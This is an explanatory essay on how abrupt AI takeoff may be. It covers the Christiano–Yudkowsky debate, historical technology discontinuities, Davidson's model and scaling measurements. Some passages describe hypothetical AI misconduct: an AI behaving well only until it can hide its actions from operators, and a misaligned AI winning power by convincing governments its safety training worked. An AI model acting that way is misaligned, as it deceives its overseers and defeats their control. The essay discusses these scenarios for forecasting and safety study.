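# Smooth AI progress and sudden real-world impact

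## What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about

Researchers use the word "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from modest influence to transforming the world, and they have argued for years over how abrupt it will be. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the question on a blog in 2008. Hanson expected inventions to accumulate over decades, while Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, argued for the gradual side in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in September 2021, and the two then argued in a chat channel. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), quotes the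 essay at length.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both accept that some measures of AI progress will look smooth. They disagree about whether steady improvement in AI systems means that their effects on the world will also grow steadily. Some of the confusion in the debate comes from switching between three meanings of "smooth". It can describe a technical metric, such as loss (the error a language model makes when predicting text; lower is better) or the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems). It can also describe usefulness, meaning how much a system helps someone do a job. Or it can describe impact, meaning what AI changes outside the laboratory, including revenue, economic output, research results, power and danger.

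A smooth curve for one of these does not guarantee a smooth curve for the others. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a toy example in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year but nobody can measure it well. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a third-tier journal reports progress on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Law may also create a gap between usefulness and impact. A driverless car could get slightly safer every month for a decade but reach the streets on a single day, when a regulator allows it.

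### Christiano's case for a gradual build-up

Christiano starts from the common observation that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it usually comes first. He concludes that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly less powerful one. That weaker system would produce economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The same reasoning applies to each earlier system. By the time the extremely powerful AI arrives, the world will already be changing fast, and Christiano expects people to be alarmed already.

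Christiano's argument for this sequence is economic. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. According to the essay as Yudkowsky and Christiano quote it, a rival could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and enjoyed six months of "absurd profits", so somebody would have done it. Christiano's claim covers quantities that many well-funded people are already working to raise, where the easy gains have gone. Developers want useful AI, so usefulness should rise continuously. He says that features nobody is trying to improve, by contrast, change rapidly all the time.

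To make the disagreement testable, Christiano proposed a criterion based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In a slow takeoff, the world economy therefore spends a few years growing at roughly 19% before growing much faster. In a fast takeoff, decisive AI arrives before weaker AI has transformed the economy.

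"Slow" is an odd label for growth at six times the present rate, which would shock every institution. Part of Christiano's point was that a slow takeoff brings large effects sooner. Yudkowsky objected that they come sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The two views date that arrival differently, so the abrupt scenario might come first on a calendar. Christiano is also less certain than the debate can make him sound. He told Alexander that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

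Human evolution is the awkward case for the gradual view. Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the number of neurons increased roughly fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. If AI development resembles that history, there may be no economically important "chimpanzee AI" to serve as a warning.

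Christiano replies that natural selection was optimising chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and skill at science or technology did little to help them survive or reproduce. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for a very long time. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from nothing to millions overnight. AI developers are looking for exactly these improvements, so they are unlikely to leave one unused.

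Yudkowsky grants that the curve should look somewhat different when engineers are aiming at general ability. But he points out that natural selection added a fairly small number of genes to an animal adapted to chimpanzee life, and the result could eventually build nuclear reactors, which no ancestor had needed. He concludes that some small design changes open up many domains at once, whatever the search was optimizing for. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether AI developers will find such a change before less general systems have become a large part of the economy. Christiano's test measures that timing. Alexander came away thinking the comparison deserved little weight on either side.

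### Most of the technology, little of the effect

Yudkowsky objects most strongly to the inference from "almost as good" to "almost as much effect". He argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. He asks where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

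A small advance in AI can have a disproportionately large effect for several reasons. A minor improvement in technique may produce a large jump in ability. AlphaGo, the program with which the AI company DeepMind beat a world-class Go player in 2016, added little to existing AI techniques, in Yudkowsky's judgement, but it still broke the trend in Go. A gradual increase in ability may also produce a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave, because they would catch it if it didn't. If its skill at concealment gradually improves until it can hide everything, it loses that reason and its behaviour may change abruptly.

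Commercial value can also rise suddenly while AI improves smoothly. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a follow-up discussion from later that month, Yudkowsky gives the example of a self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations and is "economically almost worthless". He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, similarly had few applications because it was not quite right and not quite complete. Christiano answered that GPT-3 was still dumb, and that this mattered far more than gaps in what it covered. On his view, a better model earns more even if it is still incomplete.

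Yudkowsky also expected regulation to limit AI's effect on the economy. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change very little. The law also restricts housebuilding and migration, and he expected it to restrict AI that builds houses. He therefore forecast that world output would stay near its ordinary trend until an AI appeared that could get around human institutions altogether, at which point everyone would die within seconds. World output is also the sum of many things, each with its own bottlenecks, so a breakthrough in one hardly changes the total.

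Christiano replied that some governments might well refuse to let anyone build anything, but that it was improbable that the whole world would. Factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and data centres all leave room for growth. In the same exchange in Yudkowsky and Christiano, he conceded that a hard takeoff is very likely if people decline to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it can do, and then one day change their minds. His gradual forecast assumes that people put AI to work roughly when it becomes worth using.

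The regulation argument also undermines the four-year test as a way to settle the dispute. Yudkowsky and a sceptic who expects little from AI would predict the same world output until it is too late to collect on a bet. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for earlier tests, including revenue from coding assistants, and later bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### How crowded the field is

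These examples reflect a disagreement about investment. Christiano thinks jumps are typical of neglected fields. In Go, for example, a program can leap ahead when a large laboratory starts working on the problem and the previous best program came from a lone programmer. Once an industry has spent trillions of dollars on research, as he expected the AI industry to do before AI became decisive, someone has already tried most of the ideas that would give a large, easy win. In his view, early prototypes are weak, and the big effects come after years of expensive refinement.

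Yudkowsky doubts that the money will go into the research that turns out to matter. Companies may spend a trillion dollars on what everyone calls AI research while the dangerous system grows out of a prototype outside the main line of work, on which somebody spends a billion dollars before anyone else has spent a hundred million. Only dense investment along the particular path that leads to that system would rule this out, however much the field receives in total, and nobody can check for it in advance without knowing the path.

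A later discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues came closer to the central disagreement. Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's institute, argued that what humans consider impactful has no bearing on physics. He said the power of the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) will depend on how general intelligence works, and the steam engine's modest debut is no evidence about that. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered that if only about one technology in twenty arrives with a sudden large effect, 5% is a sensible starting estimate for AI, and that he knew of no particular fact about AI that should change it much. He would reconsider if general intelligence turned out to be different in kind from what neural networks do. Yudkowsky believes it is, and speaks of a "core of generality" that language models had not reached.

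In 2022, Nate Soares, a colleague of Bensinger and Yudkowsky, named a related scenario the "sharp left turn". In this scenario, an AI's abilities begin to carry over to many new domains at about the same time, but the training that kept its behaviour acceptable does not. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind responded that year by splitting the idea into separate claims about how far abilities generalise, how suddenly they do so, whether existing safety methods then fail, and whether people could still intervene. One can therefore accept that abilities will generalise widely and still doubt that this will happen suddenly.

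### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's other main argument is about recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI helps to design better AI, which then helps to design better AI again. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing most of it. Christiano predicts in his essay that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, so the acceleration will be visible as it builds. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not work like that, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor.

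In a pile of uranium, a neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If the pile starts with 1,000 neutrons, it holds 1,000 × kⁿ after n generations. Yudkowsky chose factors of 0.999 and 1.001. After 10,000 generations, 1,000 neutrons become about 0.05 if k is 0.999, so the reaction has died out. If k is 1.001, they become about 22 million. Increasing k by 0.2% therefore multiplies the final number of neutrons by nearly 500 million.

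Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* gives a real example, the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. The neutron multiplication factor was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, reaching about 16,000 times its starting level. Fermi had calculated what would happen, but someone who assumed that 57 layers of bricks would behave much like 56 would have been in serious trouble. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, where they stress that a pile above the threshold does not behave like the smaller heaps tested before it.

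The reactor example proves that a continuous change in a cause can produce a drastic change in the outcome, but not that AI research has a threshold where this happens. Alexander doubted the analogy because a reactor constantly loses neutrons, and AI research has no obvious counterpart to that loss. Any AI that can reliably improve itself is in some sense already above the threshold, and the open question is how fast it improves. Human researchers also keep AI research moving while the machines are weak.

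Christiano argued that AI will overtake human researchers when it can improve AI about as fast as they can. He reasoned that before any AI could double its own ability in ten seconds, a weaker one must have been able to do it in a month, and a still weaker one in a year, and that the slowest of these would have overtaken humans first. In the version of the argument recorded in Christiano and Yudkowsky, when AI overtakes humans it improves itself on the same timescale as humans were improving it before.

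A simple equation shows what he has in mind. Let A be the level of AI technology, and let it grow at the rate h + rA, where h is what human researchers add each year and rA is what AI adds. While A is small, the human term dominates and progress is close to a straight line. When A is large, the AI term dominates and growth is exponential. The change from one to the other is smooth, and when the two terms are equal, progress is exactly twice as fast as humans manage alone.

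The disagreement depends on whether AI's contribution to research starts small and adds to the human one. Yudkowsky did not accept that research progress has a measurable speed, asking, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He also argued that humans took only about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being barely able to build AI, a very short time by evolutionary standards. The equivalent gap for AI, he suggested, might be a month or an hour. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. He argued that cultural change overtook biological evolution when it became as fast as biological evolution, and that there was no reason to expect it to begin infinitely fast.

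Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less here than they seem to, because the gradual view also includes a period of very fast progress. In the same conversation, Christiano described AI research doubling its speed, then doubling it again after six months, then again after three. If each interval were half the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into the twelve months from the start of that six-month interval, so something would have to interrupt the series before then.

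### People in the gaps

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, gave a different reason to expect few thresholds. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky argued that complicated systems usually contain threshold functions, that human history contains at least one (language, or culture), and that AI development will probably contain some too. Ngo replied that at every stage humans will fill in whatever the AI cannot do. An AI that writes programs but cannot check them is already useful to a person who can, so the gain is moderate when it learns to check its own work. He suggested that culture was a sharp threshold for our ancestors because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from.

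Yudkowsky accepted the mechanism but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. He argued that if early AI always works as one component in an otherwise human process, it can produce only marginally new things. Entrepreneurs will build businesses in which people do most of the work and AI does one part, take the profit and stop there. World output will barely change until an AI arrives that no longer needs the human parts and can bypass the human economy.

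According to the gap-filling argument, people smooth AI's impact for as long as they remain in the process. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens when people leave it. Christiano argues that by then people will be adding only a modest improvement, so removing them will change little. Alexander makes the same point about labour, saying that before research needs no human time at all, it will need a thousandth of an hour per breakthrough.

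That argument depends on how the human share of the work shrinks, and hours of labour may be the wrong way to measure that share. Suppose an AI finishes its part of a project in one day, and the project then waits 99 days for a human committee whose members spend an hour on it. Making the AI ten times faster would save less than a day, while removing the committee would make the whole project a hundred times faster. Gap-filling by people therefore favours Christiano's view when they supply skill, but Yudkowsky's when they mainly add delay.

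### Continuous progress in about three years

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy uses a quantitative model to separate "continuous" from "slow", which both sides often talk about as though they went together. The model estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. The estimate therefore tracks capability and leaves out how quickly anyone adopts the systems.

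The central quantity is "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all cognitive tasks as it needs to do 20% of them. How fast the world crosses that gap depends on spending on training runs, chip research and software research, on the returns to that research, and on how much of the research AI has taken over. Spending rises as the value of AI becomes obvious, and automating research speeds it up. Davidson's conservative guess is that by the time AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks in the wider economy, it will also do 20% of those in AI research, which would then run about 1.3 times as fast. A somewhat aggressive guess is 40%, which would make the research about 1.8 times as fast.

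The estimate is about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. To cross a 10,000-fold gap in three years, effective compute has to grow more than twentyfold each year. Alexander, reviewing the model in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compared the progress it predicts to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it.

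The three-year estimate is a median with a wide spread. Davidson gave about a 25% chance that the transition takes less than a year and about a 20% chance that it takes more than ten. The result is sensitive to how much computing power AGI requires. If the requirement is a hundred thousand times lower, the chance of a transition in under a year rises to about 40%. The model also interpolates smoothly between the 20% and 100% levels, so it is not evidence against a hidden threshold of the kind Yudkowsky expects.

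Davidson expected adoption to lag. If AI systems remain under control, he thought it would take around ten years to go from actually using them in 20% of economic tasks to using them in more than 95%, because of ordinary delays, political resistance and caution. If they do not remain under control, their impact could jump when they start acting without human permission, even if the progress up to that point was gradual. Even if they do remain under control, a steep enough run of the model could have the world economy double in one year before it had completed a four-year doubling. Christiano's test would count that as a fast takeoff even though none of the model's curves jumps.

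## What past technologies show

Shah's starting estimate of 5% for AI depends on how often new technologies have had sudden, large effects. In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson used this kind of evidence to argue that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that most of its value comes from many small improvements rather than a few big ones. If that holds for AI, no single team is likely to find an idea good enough to put it far ahead of the others.

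In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson discusses the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this head start, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson explains this by arguing that a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

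Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools sped up only a small part of the work. They saved researchers some typing but couldn't redesign the brains that did the thinking, whereas an AI that rewrote itself would improve the thinking too. Hanson then asked how many powerful insights about intelligence remained to be found. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

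When DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier Go programs without using human knowledge of the game, Yudkowsky offered it as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson (2018), in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, answered that one big earthquake shouldn't much change your estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. He also expected AI research to be no lumpier than other research, because citations are distributed in nearly the same way in most fields once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. He conceded that citations might track a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, and so wouldn't measure lumpiness, but he thought this unlikely.

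Hanson's claim is about the size of ideas, but small ideas can combine to produce a sudden effect. A reader of Hanson's post gave the first nuclear bomb as an example. The bomb required many small improvements, none of which could produce a nuclear explosion alone, and together they raised the yield from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT. Hanson accepted nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions to his rule.

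### Measuring jumps in years

In a more direct test, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for discontinuities in 38 technological trends (*Discontinuous progress in history*, 2020). A discontinuity is a jump above a metric's past trend, and they measured its size in years of progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it is. In its example, a metric has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. That increase would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years ahead of the trend, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke with the trend.

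AI Impacts searched for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, invited suggestions from the public, and then picked metrics for which it could find historical data. Because it did not choose the trends at random, it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

Ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity in at least one metric. They include an Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, a bridge, nuclear weapons and a superconductor. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such jump. On average, these jumps made up about 14% of a trend's progress. The rest came from smaller or less clear-cut steps, even though the researchers had picked trends that looked jumpy. This is fairly good evidence for Hanson's view of ordinary innovation.

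The jumps were also concentrated in certain kinds of metric. AI Impacts separates features, which are desirable but not the main purpose of the work, from measures of how well a product does its job. A ship's size is a feature, while the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day is a measure of performance.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities of 10+ years per trend | Discontinuities of 100+ years per trend |
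|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

This pattern fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoother in whatever people are trying hardest to improve. But six performance trends are a very small sample, and Grace leaves open whether more effort makes a trend less jumpy.

Progress often sped up after a jump. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year until 1987, when a new material set off a rise of 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking.

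### How steady progress makes a record jump

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how smooth trends can produce a jump. Until 1919 ships were the fastest way to cross, and passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the plane could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early planes flew a few hundred feet, and planes could not compete with ships until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles the crossing required.

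The record speed for crossing the Atlantic is the speed of the fastest ship or of the fastest plane that can fly 1,600 miles, whichever is higher. For sixteen years planes gained speed much faster than ships did, but this didn't affect the record because no plane could fly that far. Then, in 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. For the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic, AI Impacts counts this as a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. By contrast, the general airspeed record had only one discontinuity of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956.

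The intercontinental ballistic missile broke the military record again in 1957, and the jump was larger because of how ballistic missiles fly. They have no power for most of the flight, so they can travel far only if they start fast. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance of v²/g, where g is gravitational acceleration. To cover 1,600 miles it must start at about 5 kilometres per second, which gives an average speed over the ground of about 7,000 knots. The previous record-holder, a Lockheed Constellation, flew at 288 knots, so any ballistic missile that could cross the ocean would be many times faster. The Soviet R-7 managed about 10,000 knots, a jump of roughly 500 years of progress.

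Grace points out that someone watching both trends could have predicted this. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes, and anyone could use the width of the Atlantic to work out how fast a rocket had to be to reach another continent. A sudden effect can therefore be predictable, but only if the forecaster knows where the threshold is. Nobody has a comparable figure for how capable an AI must be to run a company or outwit its operators.

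### Jumps without impact, and impact without jumps

The steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump equal to around 400 years of progress at the previous rate. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, intended it to carry passengers to the Far East, but the demand never appeared. It apparently never filled its cargo holds, and it lost money for years until new owners used it to lay telegraph cable. Shipbuilders took about forty years to build a larger one.

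The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a 140-character message by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. It had no advantage for long messages. It took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable stopped working after about a month.

Penicillin was one of the great medical advances of the twentieth century, but AI Impacts found no jump in US syphilis deaths or cases equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deaths fell steeply around the time penicillin was introduced, but they fell fastest slightly before it could have been in wide use. A fairly effective drug already existed, and Grace suggests that penicillin's main advantage was being much less unpleasant to take. AI Impacts looked only at syphilis, so penicillin may have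 caused jumps for infections that previously had no good treatment.

The size of the jump from nuclear weapons depends on the metric. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in cost-effectiveness, but its evidence was weak. Power per kilogram mattered more because it allowed one plane to destroy a city. This fits Yudkowsky's complaint, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that progress may look gradual afterwards, when people know which metric to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time.

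Grace lists several possible explanations for the nuclear jump. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, the bomb needed a critical mass of material, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars developing it. By the time people understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. AI also receives heavy spending, but it differs on this last point because researchers have been trying to build it since the 1950s.

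### How far this applies to AI

The researchers picked trends that looked jumpy, so 32% is probably too high for technology in general. Their judgement also affected the results. For instance, if you expect ship sizes to follow an accelerating (hyperbolic) curve, the *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks from 400 years to 11 or 13. Grace expected many small errors but would have been surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

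Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. Chess ratings rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition network, helped set off the modern boom in neural networks, but it was only a few years ahead of the trend, which was based on just two years of data.

A ten-year threshold is also very high for a field that moves as fast as AI. A commenter on Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* imagined a secret trillion-dollar AI project at a time when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. That 10,000-fold increase would amount to slightly less than four years of progress at the rate AI computing power had been growing, so AI Impacts would not have counted it. Yet a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute covers the whole transition in Davidson's model. AI could therefore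 go through an entire takeoff without a discontinuity of the kind AI Impacts measured.

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been looking for jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He then assumed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four, or 8%.

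This sample is better but the measurements are rougher, because Sempere mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology and used his judgement. Sempere (2020), *Added techprior database*, gives aviation a "Big" because the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than their predecessors. A researcher on the AI Impacts study commented that the group had already investigated seven of the 12 technologies Sempere listed as plausibly having big jumps, and had confirmed big jumps in three. At that rate, about five of the 50 technologies in the sample would have had one, or 10%, so Shah's 5% is close but may be somewhat low. Sempere raised his own figure to about 30% for AI, though he admitted that he had no principled method for this.

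### Losing control before the economy speeds up

Another commenter on Sempere's post thought the exercise was nearly useless for judging AI risk, because almost anything looks continuous with enough hindsight. This commenter wanted to know how sudden the effects were for other groups, and asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs or to Tokugawa Japan.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo uses similar history to argue against Christiano's doubling test. Kokotajlo, who had worked on the AI Impacts study, thinks the date to watch for is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It would probably be a period rather than a single day, and he argues that it could easily come before world output starts to grow faster.

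Faster world economic growth and a seizure of power would both result from advances in AI, but they may require different abilities and take different lengths of time. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, and the AI has to cost less than the workers it replaces. But a political faction might be willing to pay a million dollars a day for one very clever adviser. An AI with bad aims might gain power without seizing it openly, just by persuading governments that its safety training had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid, which plenty of respected people would already be saying.

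Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, in his account, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and had forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth picked up noticeably only around 1850, so someone waiting for faster growth as a warning of European conquest would have been about 150 years late.

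The example of European expansion works best for the Americas. Britain began its conquest of India in the 1750s, and European states used industrial weapons and money to take most of inland Africa after 1880. Expansion was gradual on a world scale, although Hernán Cortés needed only two years to conquer Mexico. The example is good evidence that a huge shift in power can happen without showing up in total output, but weaker evidence that the shift will be sudden. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison, because other historical cases might fit AI better and it is unclear what would correspond to an AI with the wrong aims. He also accepts that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth, or years after it.

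One objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be dangerous, so some extra growth should come before the danger. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require automating, say, 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI might already be able to do enough of them to cause a point of no return. He agrees that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better indicator than world output.

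## What measurements of AI models show

AI developers keep far more detailed records of their systems than anyone kept of ships or explosives. With these records, researchers can trace an improvement from a lower loss in training to higher scores on particular tasks, and then to longer pieces of work that a system can finish alone. Smooth progress could turn into a jump at any of these steps.

### From loss to task scores

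Loss behaves most regularly. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts it from computing power, data and model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used version, which in simpler letters is

L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here L is the loss, p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and d is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other letters from past training runs. E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The other two terms shrink steadily as the model and its dataset grow, so the formula cannot produce a jump.

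The regularity takes work to see, though. Lourie and colleagues trained small models under many different settings, such as how fast the model adjusts while learning. They found no scaling law with 4 combinations of settings for each model size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. The smooth curve therefore describes models that developers have worked hard to tune, as Christiano would expect.

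Some abilities appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly, as Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers with less than 1% accuracy. The 13-billion-parameter model reached 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Later that year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have forecast it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

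In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases involved one of two all-or-nothing metrics, one of which gave credit only if the answer matched the target exactly. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, the same models improved gradually.

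For example, if an answer takes ten steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who scores single steps sees a gain of 19 percentage points, while one who scores whole answers sees a gain of 79.

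This explains the jump, but the jump is still real for people who use the model. Someone who needs a working program gets little from one in which nine lines out of ten are correct, so the right-hand column measures usefulness for that person. The left-hand column is a better measure for someone who can check and repair each step. Schaeffer and colleagues add that a forecaster who tracks the right underlying quantity may be able to see a jump coming, though the jump can still be sudden.

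Some jumps have nothing to do with scoring. One came from a change in how models were used: they became sharply better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Another is "grokking", which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. A small network memorised its training examples and, long afterwards, abruptly began to solve examples it had never seen.

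### Predicting scores in advance

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and its pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth, according to its 2023 technical report. Performance on other tasks was harder to predict. On some, it falls as models get larger and then rises, a pattern called U-shaped scaling, so extrapolating from the early results would get even the direction of change wrong.

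A model's average score across many tasks is easier to predict than its score on a single task. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of the research group Epoch AI extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in computing power. The forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a collection of hard tasks, and by about 18 for individual tasks. Later research has not closed this gap. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and they report that better metrics remove only some of the irregularity.

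They also report that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. This includes abilities that nobody could have predicted. So ability seems to depend consistently on loss, but it can still rise steeply over some range of loss, which developers discover only when they train a model that reaches that range.

Average performance across many tasks can rise steadily even if performance on each task jumps, because the jumps come at different times. Whether the average or the individual jumps matter more depends on the effect. The economic value of a general assistant draws on hundreds of abilities, so the average is a reasonable guide to it. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI learns to hide its actions from its operators. This depends on very few abilities, and an average gives little information about them.

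Loss also accounts for less of recent progress than it used to. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the initial run and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. The scaling law above does not cover either of these methods.

### The length of task an AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by how long tasks take human experts, which is easier to interpret. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed at a stated rate. At the 50% horizon, the agent should succeed half the time. Task length doesn't refer to how long the AI takes.

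Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR wrote 228 software tasks with automatic scoring, and had engineers attempt them against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI then attempts the tasks repeatedly without help, and METR fits a curve in which the chance of success, P, falls as the task length, t, rises:

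log(P / (1 − P)) = a − b log₂(t)

The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero. For GPT-4 it is about 4 minutes.

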